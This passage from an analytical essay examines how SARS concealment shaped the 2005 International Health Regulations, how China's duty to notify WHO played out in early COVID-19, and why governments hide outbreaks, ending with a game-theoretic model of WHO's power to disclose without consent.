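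China's leaders changed course on 17 April, the day after Bekedam spoke. Foreign criticism probably added to the pressure on them, but by then Jiang Yanyong had also exposed the false figures, the epidemic had reached the capital, and the leadership had a frightened public at home to reassure. No one can say whether the criticism would have been enough without these other pressures.

After admitting its mistakes, the government put Vice-Premier Wu Yi in charge of the health ministry, allocated two billion yuan (about $240 million) to the response and sent joint missions with WHO to the provinces. In 2004 it started an online system that let hospitals report suspected cases of 37 diseases directly to the national authorities, according to *HIV/AIDS, SARS, and COVID-19*. This partly fixed the problem of officials withholding bad news from their superiors.

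WHO also changed its tone. In its 17 May report to the Assembly, it praised Vietnam by name for prompt and open reporting. It named provinces in China as the exception to the successful containment of imported cases and counted the outbreaks in Beijing and other parts of the mainland among the most worrying. But it did not accuse the government of hiding anything. It wrote that the Chinese authorities had "issued updated data" in late March, and described failure to report as a danger that could arise "in any country". WHA56.28 does not mention China. By the time the main negotiations began, therefore, the harshest blame had ended and China had admitted fault. SARS shows that governments can write rules soon after such a quarrel, but it is weak evidence that they can do so while the accused state still denies everything.

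China took part in the revision before and after the epidemic. It had stood apart in 2001, but it commented on the early proposals and joined the unanimous adoption in 2005. Davies and colleagues see this as the clearest sign that governments' expectations had changed, because a state that had broken the emerging rule now accepted it. But China's vote is weak evidence that it had changed its mind. By their own account, no state wanted to be the one that wrecked the deal, and China had more reason than most to avoid doing so.

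### Other causes, and what the concealment added

Fear of bioterrorism also contributed to the revision. In March 1995, two months before the Assembly ordered the revision, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, and investigators later found biological agents at its headquarters. After someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, richer governments became more interested in WHO's outbreak network. The Assembly mentioned terrorism in WHA56.28, and IHR 2005 covers deliberate releases. But Davies and colleagues argue that the attacks of 2001 and the "war on terror" also distracted governments, and that the revision still lacked momentum in 2002. Bioterrorism therefore helps explain why the rules are so broad, but not why governments became so much more active after SARS.

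H5N1 avian influenza, which was spreading through Asian poultry flocks by 2004, came too late to explain the resolutions of May 2003, but it probably kept governments worried after WHO declared SARS contained in July 2003. Rodier and colleagues cite both diseases as confirmation that IHR 1969 did not fit most new diseases, and the list of diseases that states must always notify includes both SARS and new types of human influenza. Still, delegates in the working group cited SARS more often than any other example.

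It is harder to separate the effect of the epidemic from that of the concealment. If China had reported the disease in January 2003 as openly as Vietnam did in March, SARS might still have reached Toronto and Singapore by air and shown rich countries that their hospitals were vulnerable. It would still have been a deadly disease that nobody had a legal duty to report. That would have been a strong argument for a wider duty to notify, and perhaps for building laboratories in poorer countries. The human rights protections in the new rules, which WHO first put into a draft as SARS spread, also have little to do with concealment, since they limit what governments may do to travellers.

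An openly reported epidemic would have done much less to strengthen WHO's authority to use unofficial information. Governments had endorsed the use of unofficial reports in 2001, but during SARS they saw WHO learn from individuals in hospitals what the ministry would not admit. The most plausible separate effect of the concealment is that it gave governments a reason to accept a power that would also apply to them. This effect cannot be separated exactly from that of the epidemic itself, because the concealment probably made the epidemic larger and therefore accounts for an unknown share of the alarm it caused.

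Scholars also disagree about why SARS moved governments to act. Andrew Price-Smith, a political scientist, argued that they were protecting their economies and that the new rules only updated an old tool. Davies and colleagues reply that SARS changed what governments thought a responsible state should do. Their best evidence is that nearly every affected country except China reported its cases to WHO without a legal duty to do so. But reporting also brought expert help and public praise, so self-interest could explain much of this cooperation. Both sides agree that SARS mattered, and the evidence does not require choosing between them here.

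The revision began before SARS, and the concealment alone did not cause it. The epidemic most likely helped the revision meet its 2005 deadline after it had missed earlier ones. Most of the main ideas were already in the 2002 proposals, so SARS changed the text less than people often suppose. Its clearest effect was on WHO's powers, which governments both strengthened and limited.

In *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security*, Fidler (2005) called the new rules a "seminal event" in the relationship between international law and public health. Since 2002, the rules' main ideas had changed much less than governments' willingness to accept them.

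## The duty to notify, and how it held in the first weeks of COVID-19

In early 2003 no rule obliged China to tell WHO about an unexplained pneumonia. IHR 2005 introduced that obligation when it entered into force in June 2007. When doctors in Wuhan were treating patients for an unexplained pneumonia at the end of 2019, later named COVID-19, the government had a duty to report it.

### What a government must report, and by when

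Each state bound by IHR 2005 must name a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour and that handles official reports. When something happens on the state's own territory, its officials have these duties:

- They assess the event using a test in Annex 2. Baker and Fidler point out that Annex 1 gives national authorities 48 hours for this and expects local health offices to be able to report upwards immediately.
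- If the event may amount to a public health emergency of international concern, Article 6 gives them 24 hours after the assessment to notify WHO. They must also report any health measures they have taken in response, and then keep sending WHO accurate details such as laboratory results and numbers of cases and deaths.
- Article 7 extends the duty to share information to unexpected or unusual events, whatever their origin.
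- If an event does not meet the test but might still matter to other countries, Article 8 encourages them to consult WHO.
- If WHO hears of an event from someone else and sends a verification request, Article 10 gives them 24 hours to respond.

Article 6 sets a low threshold for reporting because it covers events that "may" be an international emergency. IHR 2005 defines such an emergency as an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and could require a coordinated response. Only WHO's Director-General can declare one, after consulting a committee of experts, so a government has to report before anyone is sure that there is an emergency. Officials who can't decide whether to report can consult WHO under Article 8, which makes uncertainty a weak reason for not contacting it.

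The deadlines are looser than a duty to report within 72 hours of detection, which is how *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* (Kohl, Arthur and colleagues, 2012) describes them. That figure is the sum of the 48 hours allowed for assessment and the 24 hours allowed for notifying WHO. But the 48 hours apply to the national authorities, and a doctor in a district hospital may detect an outbreak weeks before the ministry hears of it. The 24 hours start only when the assessment ends, so officials who drag out the assessment also postpone the deadline for notifying WHO.

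Several governments later tried to fix this. In the proposals that WHO (2023) compiled, Russia and Malaysia wanted to write the 48 hours into Article 6 itself and count them from when the focal point hears of the event. India, the United States and New Zealand proposed much the same. In the text of the 2024 amendments published by the Council of the European Union, the 24 hours still run from the assessment.

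Focal points also have less independence than their role suggests. Hardiman, who worked in the WHO department that coordinated the rules, wrote in 2012 that all but one of the states had set one up. She reported that they mostly confirmed events WHO had already heard about from informal sources such as the media, and that some could not send a message without clearance from someone more senior. Democracies have this step too. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the British focal point seeks sign-off from the health ministry before it notifies WHO even of a confirmed case of a disease that states must always report. The protocol still requires notification within 24 hours of confirmation, so clearance need not cause much delay, but it gives a ministry the chance to hold up a report.

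### The test in Annex 2

Annex 2 is a flowchart, printed on a single page of WHO's *International Health Regulations* (2008). An official starts at one of three points, depending on the disease:

- A single case of smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or SARS requires notification, with no further questions.
- Cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola always require an assessment, as do diseases of special regional concern such as dengue.
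- Any other event that could be of international concern also requires an assessment, even if nobody knows the cause.

The assessment consists of four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

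Two "yes" answers make notification compulsory. With fewer, the official does not notify but must go through the questions again when more information arrives.

On 31 December 2019, the public information from Wuhan described little more than a cluster of viral pneumonia of unknown cause. Nobody had confirmed a disease on the first list, so the cluster required an assessment. It was clearly unusual and probably serious, though a cautious official might have wanted to know how many patients were dying. The risk of international spread was harder to judge, because it depended on whether the patients had infected one another or had all caught it from the same source.

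The fourth question was easier to answer. After SARS, any Chinese official could expect other countries to react to an unexplained pneumonia, and by 1 January both Taiwan and Hong Kong had announced that they would screen arriving travellers. Screening is milder than a ban, but it suggested that bans might follow. The answer to at least two of the questions was therefore "yes", and China had to notify WHO even if its officials saw no sign that the disease was spreading between people.

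Under the fourth question in Annex 2, a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions counts towards a government's duty to report an outbreak, even though fear of such restrictions is one of the main reasons to keep an outbreak quiet.

The same test would have required notification from Guangdong in January 2003. SARS would not have been on the first list, because nobody had identified it yet, but an unexplained pneumonia that was infecting health workers was both serious and unusual. The deadline is less certain. The Ministry of Health's experts were in Guangzhou by 20 January. If the 48 hours had started then, the ministry would have had to notify WHO by 23 January, 19 days before it gave WHO its first figures. But according to Chan and colleagues, the province did not inform the central government until 8 February, which would have made the deadline 11 February, the day the ministry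 did inform WHO.

On one reading of the facts, China could have met the national deadlines of IHR 2005 even though its provincial officials had known of the disease for more than a month. It would still have broken the rules, because the province had not passed the news up immediately. But a duty to report "immediately" is harder to enforce than a deadline in hours, and officials in Beijing could have blamed Guangdong for the delay.

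### How officials apply the test

The duty to notify depends on judgement, so its reliability depends on the officials who make that judgement. For *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011), Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues sent descriptions of ten invented events to the focal points of 193 states, and 142 responded between November 2009 and January 2010. For each event, the officials answered the four questions and then decided whether the rules required notifying WHO. Seven outside experts did the same, and an answer became the standard if at least five of them agreed on it.

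The experts considered five of the events notifiable. One was a pneumonia resembling SARS that had killed health workers. For each of the five, between 76 and 91 per cent of the focal points agreed with the experts. They were much less accurate about the four events that the experts would not have reported, and the median focal point got only two of those right. (The experts could not agree about the tenth event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease.)

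About 64 per cent of the officials also broke the rule that two "yes" answers require notification at least once, which affected 15 per cent of all decisions. On average these errors led to fewer reports. Across the nine events that needed the four questions, 71 per cent of focal points found at least two criteria met, but only 66 per cent judged the event notifiable. They often disagreed about the risk of international spread, even for the pneumonia resembling SARS. Lack of practice may explain some of this, since 18 per cent of respondents had not used Annex 2 in the previous year. Those who used it more often, and those from richer countries, agreed with the experts more, but these factors explained only 15 per cent of the variation.

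A second test used real outbreaks. Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, had an investigator apply Annex 2 to 175 past events, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The investigator would have reported 44 of the 46 events they judged to be of concern and 80 of the other 129. Heymann and his co-author Giesecke had helped to run the revision at WHO, so they had a stake in the result, but the experts did not know what the investigator had decided about each event.

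Both studies suggest that Annex 2 catches most dangerous events but also produces many unnecessary reports. For a warning system, unnecessary reports are better than missed events, at least while governments send few notifications. Kohl and colleagues report, for example, that between 2007 and the end of 2011, WHO posted only 24 events from the United States on its secure website, half of them associated with influenza.

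The wording of Annex 2 is unlikely to explain a government's failure to report something like the Wuhan cluster, since most focal points could recognize a suspicious pneumonia described in a questionnaire. Haustein and colleagues conclude that WHO probably receives few early reports because of obstacles inside countries, such as weak surveillance, poor communication between offices, and political or economic worries. Their survey could not measure those worries, because officials faced no political or economic consequences for their anonymous answers. Respondents may also have said they would report an event because that seemed the more acceptable answer.

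### From the Wuhan notices to the emergency declaration

The Wuhan Municipal Health Commission issued urgent notices about the disease on 30 December 2019. WHO found out the next day from public reports, not from China's focal point. Its office in China saw a press release about "viral pneumonia" on the commission's website, and its outbreak-monitoring staff saw a media report about the same cluster on ProMED, an international outbreak-watch service. Channels TV's *Ten key moments in WHO's Covid-19 response* (2021) describes both discoveries.

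The most detailed official account of the following weeks is *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. The panel carried out the independent review that the World Health Assembly had called for in 2020. According to the report's chronology, WHO's regional office asked China for more information, and Chinese officials met WHO for a technical briefing on 3 January. WHO mentioned the cases on Twitter on 4 January. On 5 January it alerted all governments through its restricted website for focal points and published its first public bulletin on the outbreak.

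Whether China met its deadlines is a close question. If the national authorities first heard of the cluster on 31 December, the 72 hours for assessing and notifying ended on 3 January, the day of the briefing. If they heard on 30 December, the briefing was a day late. China had only 24 hours to reply to WHO's request, so the briefing was on time if WHO asked on 2 January and late if it asked earlier. A briefing in response to a request also isn't quite the same as a notification, which the government is supposed to send without being asked. In practice, though, WHO had an official account four days after the city's notices.

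Laboratories abroad next needed the virus's genome, its full genetic sequence, to design tests. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost all of it by 2 January. A draft sequence became public on 11 January, the same day hospitals and other facilities in Wuhan received a test developed by China's disease control centre. WHO published its first protocol for a laboratory test on 13 January. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China that day, in a woman who had travelled from Wuhan on 8 January, and Japan reported a case on 15 January.

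Foreign governments also needed to know whether people were infecting one another. In the first weeks of January, WHO warned that this was possible but kept saying that there was no definitive evidence. On 19 January, its regional office wrote on Twitter that there was evidence of limited transmission between people. A team sent to Wuhan by the national authorities confirmed transmission on Chinese television on 20 January, and WHO confirmed it the next day. Until the authorities locked down Wuhan on 23 January, the city had few restrictions on movement, and its people were travelling widely in China and abroad. By then, China had reported 581 cases and 17 deaths.

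WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and was divided over whether to recommend an emergency declaration. It met again a week later, and on 30 January the Director-General declared a public health emergency of international concern. By then there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China.

WHO had moved faster in 2009. Andrus, Aguilera and colleagues (2010), in *Global health security and the International Health Regulations*, recount that the United States notified WHO of a new influenza virus in two boys on 18 April. The emergency committee first met on 25 April, and WHO declared an emergency as a result. The decision was easier in 2009 because states must always report a new subtype of influenza, and the virus soon turned up in Mexico as well. The alert came from the United States, which had identified the virus, although Mexico had the larger outbreak. Severe respiratory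 illness had been spreading in Mexico for some weeks before anyone there identified the virus, so a country can be late to warn others without hiding anything.

### What the Independent Panel found

The panel praised doctors and laboratory staff in Wuhan for quickly investigating suspicious clusters, and researchers for rapidly sequencing the virus. It also found that information about cases and their characteristics "was not available quickly enough". Its interim report had been blunter about the authorities' response. According to The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*, it concluded that local and national health authorities in China could have applied public health measures "more forcefully" after the first cases.

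The panel's main criticism in *How an outbreak became a pandemic* is that the alert system was too slow for a fast-moving respiratory disease and some of the rules on sharing information were too vague. It called IHR 2005 "a conservative instrument" that constrains rapid action, because WHO has to follow formal procedures that are slower than the spread of news online.

The panel criticized WHO for waiting for proof of transmission between people. It argued that when a new respiratory disease appears, everyone should assume it spreads between people until someone shows otherwise. This is persuasive for hospitals, where masks and isolation do little harm if the assumption turns out to be wrong, but less obviously right for travel and trade. Alarm over the Surat plague cost India heavily, and governments that expect such losses have another reason to delay their reports. WHO could have told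 hospitals to assume the disease spread between people while still asking governments not to close their borders.

The panel also thought that WHO had declared the emergency too late. It concluded in its final report, quoted in Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*, that the Wuhan outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. On that view, the committee's division delayed the declaration by eight days. It is doubtful that the delay mattered much, because by the panel's own account most governments did not respond adequately even after the declaration. The panel called February "a lost month", and many governments took no serious action until their own hospitals were filling up.

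Thailand had activated its emergency operations centre by 4 January, Vietnam's deputy prime minister called for an urgent action plan on 16 January, and Singapore set up a ministerial task force on 22 January. All three acted before the declaration, using the same public information as everyone else. The panel notes that most of the governments that reacted early had experience of SARS or of MERS, another dangerous respiratory disease. These governments already knew how dangerous an unexplained pneumonia could be, so the warning was more useful to them.

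### Which delays were concealment

Concealment can explain only some of the delays of December and January.

The cases that nobody recognized in December went unreported out of ignorance, since no government could have reported infections it hadn't found. Later analysis showed that the outbreak was much larger, both inside and outside China, than anyone had recorded at the time. The panel cites estimates that about one infected person in five or six never has symptoms, and early screening looked for people who had symptoms or had travelled from affected areas.

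The failure to notify WHO before WHO asked was probably a breach of duty, or at least a poor way of carrying it out. But it was hardly concealment, since Wuhan's health authority had announced the cluster on a public website, where WHO's own staff found it. The few days until the briefing look like slow procedure, if they were a delay at all.

The genome is harder to judge. A Chinese laboratory had nearly the whole sequence for nine days while laboratories abroad that could have used it did not. The laboratory may have spent some of that time completing and checking the sequence, since a mistake would have spoiled tests around the world, and that would be slow procedure or ordinary scientific care. If officials told it to hold back a sequence it considered good enough to share, the delay was concealment, however short. The dates alone can't show which happened. Even so, the delay mattered,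 because the woman whose infection Thailand confirmed on 13 January had left Wuhan while the sequence was still unpublished.

The delay over transmission between people lasted longer and probably did more damage. Twenty days passed between the city's press release and the announcement on Chinese television. Anyone who knew during that time that patients were infecting others and kept it from WHO was concealing it, but waiting for better evidence of a suspicion was the mistake that the panel criticizes, and WHO made it too. As in 2003, the case for concealment therefore depends on what particular officials in Wuhan and Beijing knew before 20 January. WHO's statements don't settle this, since it could have lacked definitive evidence either because China was withholding it or because nobody had collected it.

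WHO alerted governments five days after it learned of the cluster, but only two days after the Chinese briefing. It was slow to declare an emergency because experts disagreed about facts that were by then mostly public. When governments did little in February, they could no longer claim to be uninformed, because the Director-General had told WHO's Executive Board on 4 February of more than 20,000 confirmed cases in China and 176 in 24 other countries.

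The table compares the main intervals with those of 2003. "First official action" means the arrival of Guangdong's experts in Heyuan on 2 January 2003 and the Wuhan notices of 30 December 2019.

| Interval | SARS | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| First official action to public announcement | 40 days (2 January to 11 February) | 1 day (30 to 31 December) |
| First official action to government's first information for WHO | 40 days (2 January to 11 February) | 4 days (30 December to 3 January) |
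| WHO hears from another source to government's first information | 1 day (10 to 11 February) | 3 days (31 December to 3 January) |
| Government's first information to WHO's main alarm | 32 days (11 February to 15 March) | 27 days (3 to 30 January) |

The comparison makes China look slightly better than it should. Doctors in Wuhan were investigating before the notices went out, so the true interval for COVID-19 was longer than four days. The two alarms also differ, since WHO issued emergency travel recommendations in 2003 and made a formal declaration in 2020. The table's account of SARS leaves out WHO's inquiry of December 2002, which China answered with information about influenza.

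Even with these allowances, the difference in the first two rows is too large to be explained by the choice of dates. The third row shows that China answered outside reports within days both times, but in 2003 those reports reached WHO only after officials had kept the disease secret for more than a month. The last row shows much less improvement, although WHO had a formal procedure for raising the alarm by the time of COVID-19.

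### Whether the duty failed

One reading of these weeks is that the duty to notify failed. WHO learned of the outbreak from a website and an outbreak-watch service, although IHR 2005 was supposed to make relying on such sources unnecessary. Information about cases then came too slowly, and the disease reached at least 18 other countries before WHO declared an emergency. *World could have prevented COVID-19 catastrophe*, a press report on the panel's findings, reports more than 3.3 million deaths by May 2021.

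But IHR 2005 also let WHO use unofficial reports and demand answers about them. That worked in Wuhan, where WHO noticed the cluster, asked about it, got a briefing and warned every government within five days. The deaths are also weak evidence against the duty to notify, because most came after governments had known about the virus for months and failed to contain it.

A second reading is that the duty partly worked. The shorter intervals support this, but it is harder to show that IHR 2005 shortened them. China already had the online reporting system it started after SARS, and its laboratories could now sequence an unknown virus within days. China's leaders also remembered the damage the SARS cover-up had done them. All this might have happened without the new rules, though IHR 2005 did require every state to improve its surveillance. News also travelled faster than in 2003. If Wuhan's health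 authority expected word of the disease to get out anyway, it had less to gain from silence, whatever the law required.

Governments refused in 2005 to create penalties for breaking the duty, but penalties would have been difficult to apply. The deadline for notification depends on when officials began and finished their assessment, and the government knows those dates better than anyone else. The duty to keep WHO informed has no clear measure of how much information is enough, so it would be hard to prove that China broke it by being slow to share information about cases or transmission. The lack of penalties may have weakened the duty, and it explains why WHO had to be patient with China in January 2020, when it depended on Chinese officials for nearly everything it knew about the disease. But governments would have had to write more precise rules before anyone could enforce them.

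Enforcing the duty to notify would not have prevented the failures outside China either. Article 6 of IHR 2005 requires a government to tell others about a dangerous outbreak, but it does not require the governments that receive the warning to act on it.

The second reading fits the first few days best. WHO got an answer in days, where SARS had taken weeks, because China had a duty to disclose the outbreak's existence and WHO had the power to ask. The duty was much weaker once WHO knew about the cluster and needed details that only China could supply. By 3 January Chinese officials could no longer keep the outbreak secret, but they still controlled how soon other countries learned that it was spreading from person to person.

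## Why governments conceal, and whether WHO's power to speak first deters them

Even when governments are legally required to report an outbreak to WHO, they have a reason to hesitate, because other states may respond with trade and travel restrictions that the reporting government cannot stop. IHR 2005 addresses this mainly through WHO's information authority, its power to speak about an outbreak without the affected state's consent. A government gains less by keeping quiet if WHO will speak anyway. But this deters concealment only if WHO can learn of the outbreak without the government's help and is willing to share what it knows.

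### What reporting costs, and what it can bring

Peru and India suffered heavy losses after reporting outbreaks in the 1990s, but two cases do not show that governments respond to such losses by hiding outbreaks. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) looked for evidence of this in the reports that 54 African countries sent to WHO between 1966 and 2002 about meningococcal meningitis, a dangerous infection around the brain.

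Governments' incentives to report meningitis changed twice in that period. After a large outbreak in 1987 associated with the Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination requirements, so reporting meningitis could make travel harder for a country's citizens. After another large outbreak in 1996, a new international scheme supplied vaccines to countries that reported meningitis. Reporting fell after the first change and rose after the second.

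This is to be expected if governments weigh the consequences of a report before sending it. The rise is weaker evidence than the fall, because the offer of vaccine also gave health workers a better reason to look for cases. It still suggests that help can encourage reporting where a legal duty alone has not.

Governments may also report outbreaks late because they lack the capacity to detect them. In *Concealing Disease* (2019), Catherine Worsnop of the University of Maryland compiled data on how promptly states reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014 and tested whether incapacity alone could explain the delays. She found evidence that unwillingness also contributed, and concluded that better surveillance is critical but may not be enough unless policy also reduces the economic and political harm that governments risk by reporting. Because reporting dates do not reveal motives, the study can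 find signs of unwillingness across many outbreaks but cannot show that any particular delay was concealment.

Field epidemiologists surveyed for *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) reported both shortages of staff, time and diagnostic tests and political and bureaucratic obstacles below the national level. WHO's power to speak first does little about those local obstacles because it puts pressure on a national ministry, which may be waiting for news from a district official who is afraid to send it.

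A government can also avoid bad news by not looking for it. A country that expects to suffer for what its laboratories find has less reason to fund them. Fear of barriers can thus help cause a missed outbreak even when the government conceals nothing it knows. An earlier formal analysis, *Incentives for Surveillance and Reporting* (2011), therefore examines the incentive to look for outbreaks together with the incentive to report them.

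That analysis also covers "preemptive sanctions", which other states impose because they fear an outbreak that no one has yet confirmed. These sanctions can weaken a government's reason to stay silent. A government that already faces barriers because of a rumour has less to lose by reporting, and it may gain if its figures are less frightening than the rumour.

### Why other states do not hold back

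Governments could remove much of the incentive to conceal outbreaks by promising not to overreact to them, but Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, explains why such a promise is hard to believe. In the long run, every government gets earlier warnings if countries can report outbreaks safely. But when a dangerous disease appears abroad, some leaders come under immediate pressure to protect their own public, while the benefit of encouraging the next country to report is distant and shared with everyone else. Even a leader who made the promise sincerely may have good political reasons to break it. The country with the outbreak can foresee this, so the promise does not reassure it.

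States have often broken the promise. In 1965, 33 countries responded to cholera in Iran and nearby countries with stricter measures than the rules allowed. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the first test of IHR 2005, 47 states imposed trade or travel barriers against WHO's advice. Many of them banned pork from the United States, which warned them to lift the bans but apparently punished no one.

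IHR 2005 lets WHO publicize which states impose excessive barriers, but WHO did not use this power in 2009 or during the 2014 Ebola epidemic. Worsnop finds its reluctance understandable, since WHO depends on the same governments for money and cooperation. Without that publicity, governments could ignore its advice with few consequences.

The Ebola epidemic let Worsnop study when barriers begin. Guinea reported its first cases in March 2014, but WHO did not declare a public health emergency of international concern until 8 August. She used newspapers and government documents to record whether and when each of WHO's 194 member states imposed barriers between 23 March 2014 and 21 January 2015. WHO had advised against a general ban on travel or trade, so she counted measures such as cancelled flights, visa restrictions and compulsory certificates showing that travellers were free of Ebola.

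She found that 44 states had imposed barriers, but only Gambia and Bahrain did so before the declaration. The other 42 began on 9 August or later, and almost half of the 44 acted within two weeks of the declaration. Allowing for the number of Ebola cases, about 1.29 more countries a day imposed barriers in those two weeks than at other times, or about 18 more countries in all. Neither cases nor deaths predicted new barriers. Media coverage did, but the rate of new barriers was still higher in those two weeks after she allowed for it.

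This suggests that the declaration, which was intended to bring help, also prompted the measures that make countries afraid to report. But the United States had brought two infected health workers home on 2 August and Spain had confirmed a case on 7 August, and these events could also have contributed. Worsnop partly answers this by showing that richer countries were no more likely than others to impose barriers in the two weeks after the declaration, so fear in richer countries probably does not explain the pattern. A second wave of barriers came in mid-October, after the first infection inside the United States, without any new declaration. The declaration probably affected when governments imposed barriers, but it is less clear that fewer would eventually have done so without it.

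In November 2021, scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified a new variant of the COVID-19 virus with unusually many mutations, and South Africa promptly reported it to WHO on 24 November. Within two days, Britain had suspended flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours, and the European Union and the United States had announced travel restrictions. WHO, which named the variant Omicron on 26 November, cautioned against such measures. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in sequencing viruses.

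Dutch laboratories then found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so the variant had reached Europe before South Africa reported it. Any government that later found a new variant could see that South Africa, like Peru and India, had suffered for its openness.

Barriers sometimes help, however. Koopmans (2020) recounts in *A Virus That Knows No Borders* that WHO, the European Union and the German authorities maintained until mid-March 2020 that closing borders would not keep COVID-19 out. On 17 March the European Union closed its own external borders. Ge cites a research review that found travel measures effective early in the pandemic. Border measures were also common among the countries that COVID-19 reached last, though many of these countries were remote, and limited testing may have made some appear free of the virus for longer than they were.

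Travel barriers usually delay a disease's arrival. In the influenza pandemics that began in 1889, 1918, 1957 and 2009, even half as much international travel beforehand was associated with the disease arriving only one or two weeks later. That delay is valuable if a government uses it to prepare hospitals, but otherwise nearly useless. Banning travel from a single country also achieves little once the disease is spreading elsewhere, as Omicron was.

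Barriers sometimes work, so governments would probably break a flat rule against them. Even justified barriers hurt the country that gave the warning, so stopping the unjustified ones would not remove the whole incentive to conceal. The affected country would still need help or compensation for the remaining harm.

### What WHO can find out and pass on

The Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), a Canadian system, has scanned online media in several languages since 1997 and picked up reports of influenza in China in November 2002. In 2000 WHO set up the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) to work with outside institutions on tracking and containing outbreaks. A team at WHO's headquarters reviews incoming reports, and if an event looks important, WHO asks the affected country to verify it.

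Under Article 9 of IHR 2005, WHO must check an unofficial report with the affected state before acting on it. It must also share the information it receives with governments, and it may keep a source confidential only where this is "duly justified". This gives limited protection to a doctor who fears punishment for contacting WHO. The risk matters in practice, since unofficial reports contradicted governments' accounts of MERS in Saudi Arabia in 2012 and of Ebola in Guinea in early 2014.

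Article 10 allows WHO to speak without a state's consent. After asking the state for verification, WHO offers to work with it to assess the danger. If the state refuses, paragraph 4 allows WHO to share what it knows with other governments "when justified by the magnitude of the public health risk". A government may therefore be able to delay disclosure by accepting the offer and then supplying very little.

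WHO's public bulletin, *Disease Outbreak News*, relies on Article 11.4, which allows WHO to publish information about an event if other information about it is already public. WHO can therefore confirm or correct a rumour, but it has less freedom to reveal something nobody else has mentioned.

This leaves much to WHO's judgement. From January 2013 to February 2014 it tracked 273 events in its internal system and posted 56 on its restricted website for governments. Many of the others were probably false alarms or local problems, but a government with an outbreak could reasonably hope that WHO would not post it.

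WHO has few other ways to put pressure on governments. Ge notes that member states' compulsory dues supply less than a fifth of its budget, and that it can spend only 3.9 per cent of voluntary contributions as it chooses. It therefore cannot pay a government much for reporting, but it can release information that leads other states to act.

### A model of the decision to report

In a January 2025 working paper, Ge built a formal model of how WHO's power to speak first might deter concealment. The model has three players: the leader of a country with an outbreak, WHO, and the other states, by which she mainly means rich Western ones such as the United States, Britain, France and Germany.

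The leader and WHO know whether the outbreak is severe, but the other states do not. The leader decides whether to report it. WHO then decides whether to tell the other states, with or without the leader's consent. Finally, those states choose how much aid to send, *m*, and how strict a ban to impose, *b*, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

In a severe outbreak, the players have these payoffs:

- **The leader** loses 1 − *m* to the disease, because aid reduces the damage, and another *b* to the ban. If the leader hides the outbreak and WHO reveals it, the leader also loses a little reputation, ε.
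- **WHO** wants to contain the disease. Both aid and bans help with that in the model, so WHO loses 1 − *m* − *b*. Speaking without the leader's consent costs it a further *p*, because governments may respond by cooperating less. Ge represents the 2005 reform as a fall in *p*.
- **The other states** also lose 1 − *m* − *b*, because the disease spreads to them. In addition they bear a share α of the affected country's losses, where α runs from 0 for a completely isolated country to 1 for a fully integrated one. Aid costs them γ*m*²/2 and bans cost them λ*b*²/2, plus some fixed administrative costs. Ge assumes that aid is more expensive than bans, so γ is larger than λ.

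The other states act on μ, their estimate of the probability that the outbreak is severe. They increase aid until a little more would cost as much as it saves. Extra aid saves them μ by limiting the spread of the disease and αμ through their ties to the affected country, and it costs them γ*m*, which gives:

*m* = μ(1 + α)/γ

Extra restrictions also save them μ. But these restrictions cost them α in disruption, since they are cutting off a country they have ties with, as well as λ*b* to impose. A ban cannot be less than zero, so:

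*b* = max{(μ − α)/λ, 0}

Closer ties therefore bring a country more aid and weaker bans. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* (2026) likewise points out that lost trade may hurt the country imposing a restriction as well as the country it targets.

The following example of how this affects the leader uses illustrative numbers, not estimates. In it, the other states are certain that the outbreak is severe (μ = 1), γ is 2.5 and λ is 2.

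| | Isolated country (α = 0) | Integrated country (α = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Aid, *m* | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Ban, *b* | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Leader reports | −1.10 | −0.38 |
| Leader hides, WHO stays silent | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Leader hides, WHO speaks | −1.10 − ε | −0.38 − ε |

The integrated country's leader does better by reporting the outbreak, regardless of what WHO does. The isolated country's leader prefers to hide it, because the ban would do more harm than the aid would do good. But if WHO is going to speak anyway, hiding the outbreak brings the same ban and aid, plus a loss of reputation, so the leader reports it.

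A country loses nothing overall by reporting once aid is at least as large as the loss from the ban, which in this example requires α to reach (γ − λ)/(γ + λ), or about 0.11. WHO is willing to speak without consent if *m* + *b* is greater than *p*, its loss from speaking. For the isolated country *m* + *b* is 0.9, so WHO stays silent if *p* is 1 and speaks if *p* is 0.5.

The leader anticipates this and reports first, so in the model WHO never has to carry out its threat. That makes the power hard to assess in practice. We would never see WHO reveal an outbreak against a government's wishes if the power deterred every government, or if WHO were too timid to use it and governments knew that.

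The isolated country gets −1.1, slightly worse than the −1 it would get if it could keep the outbreak secret. WHO's power thus secures a warning for everyone else but doesn't reduce the reporting country's loss. Making bans more expensive for the states that impose them would reduce that loss. If λ rose from 2 to 3 in the example, the ban would fall to 0.33 and the isolated country would get −0.93 by reporting, so its leader would report without any threat. (This drops Ge's assumption that aid costs more than bans.) More generous aid could have the same effect, and the rise in meningitis reports after 1996 suggests that it sometimes does.

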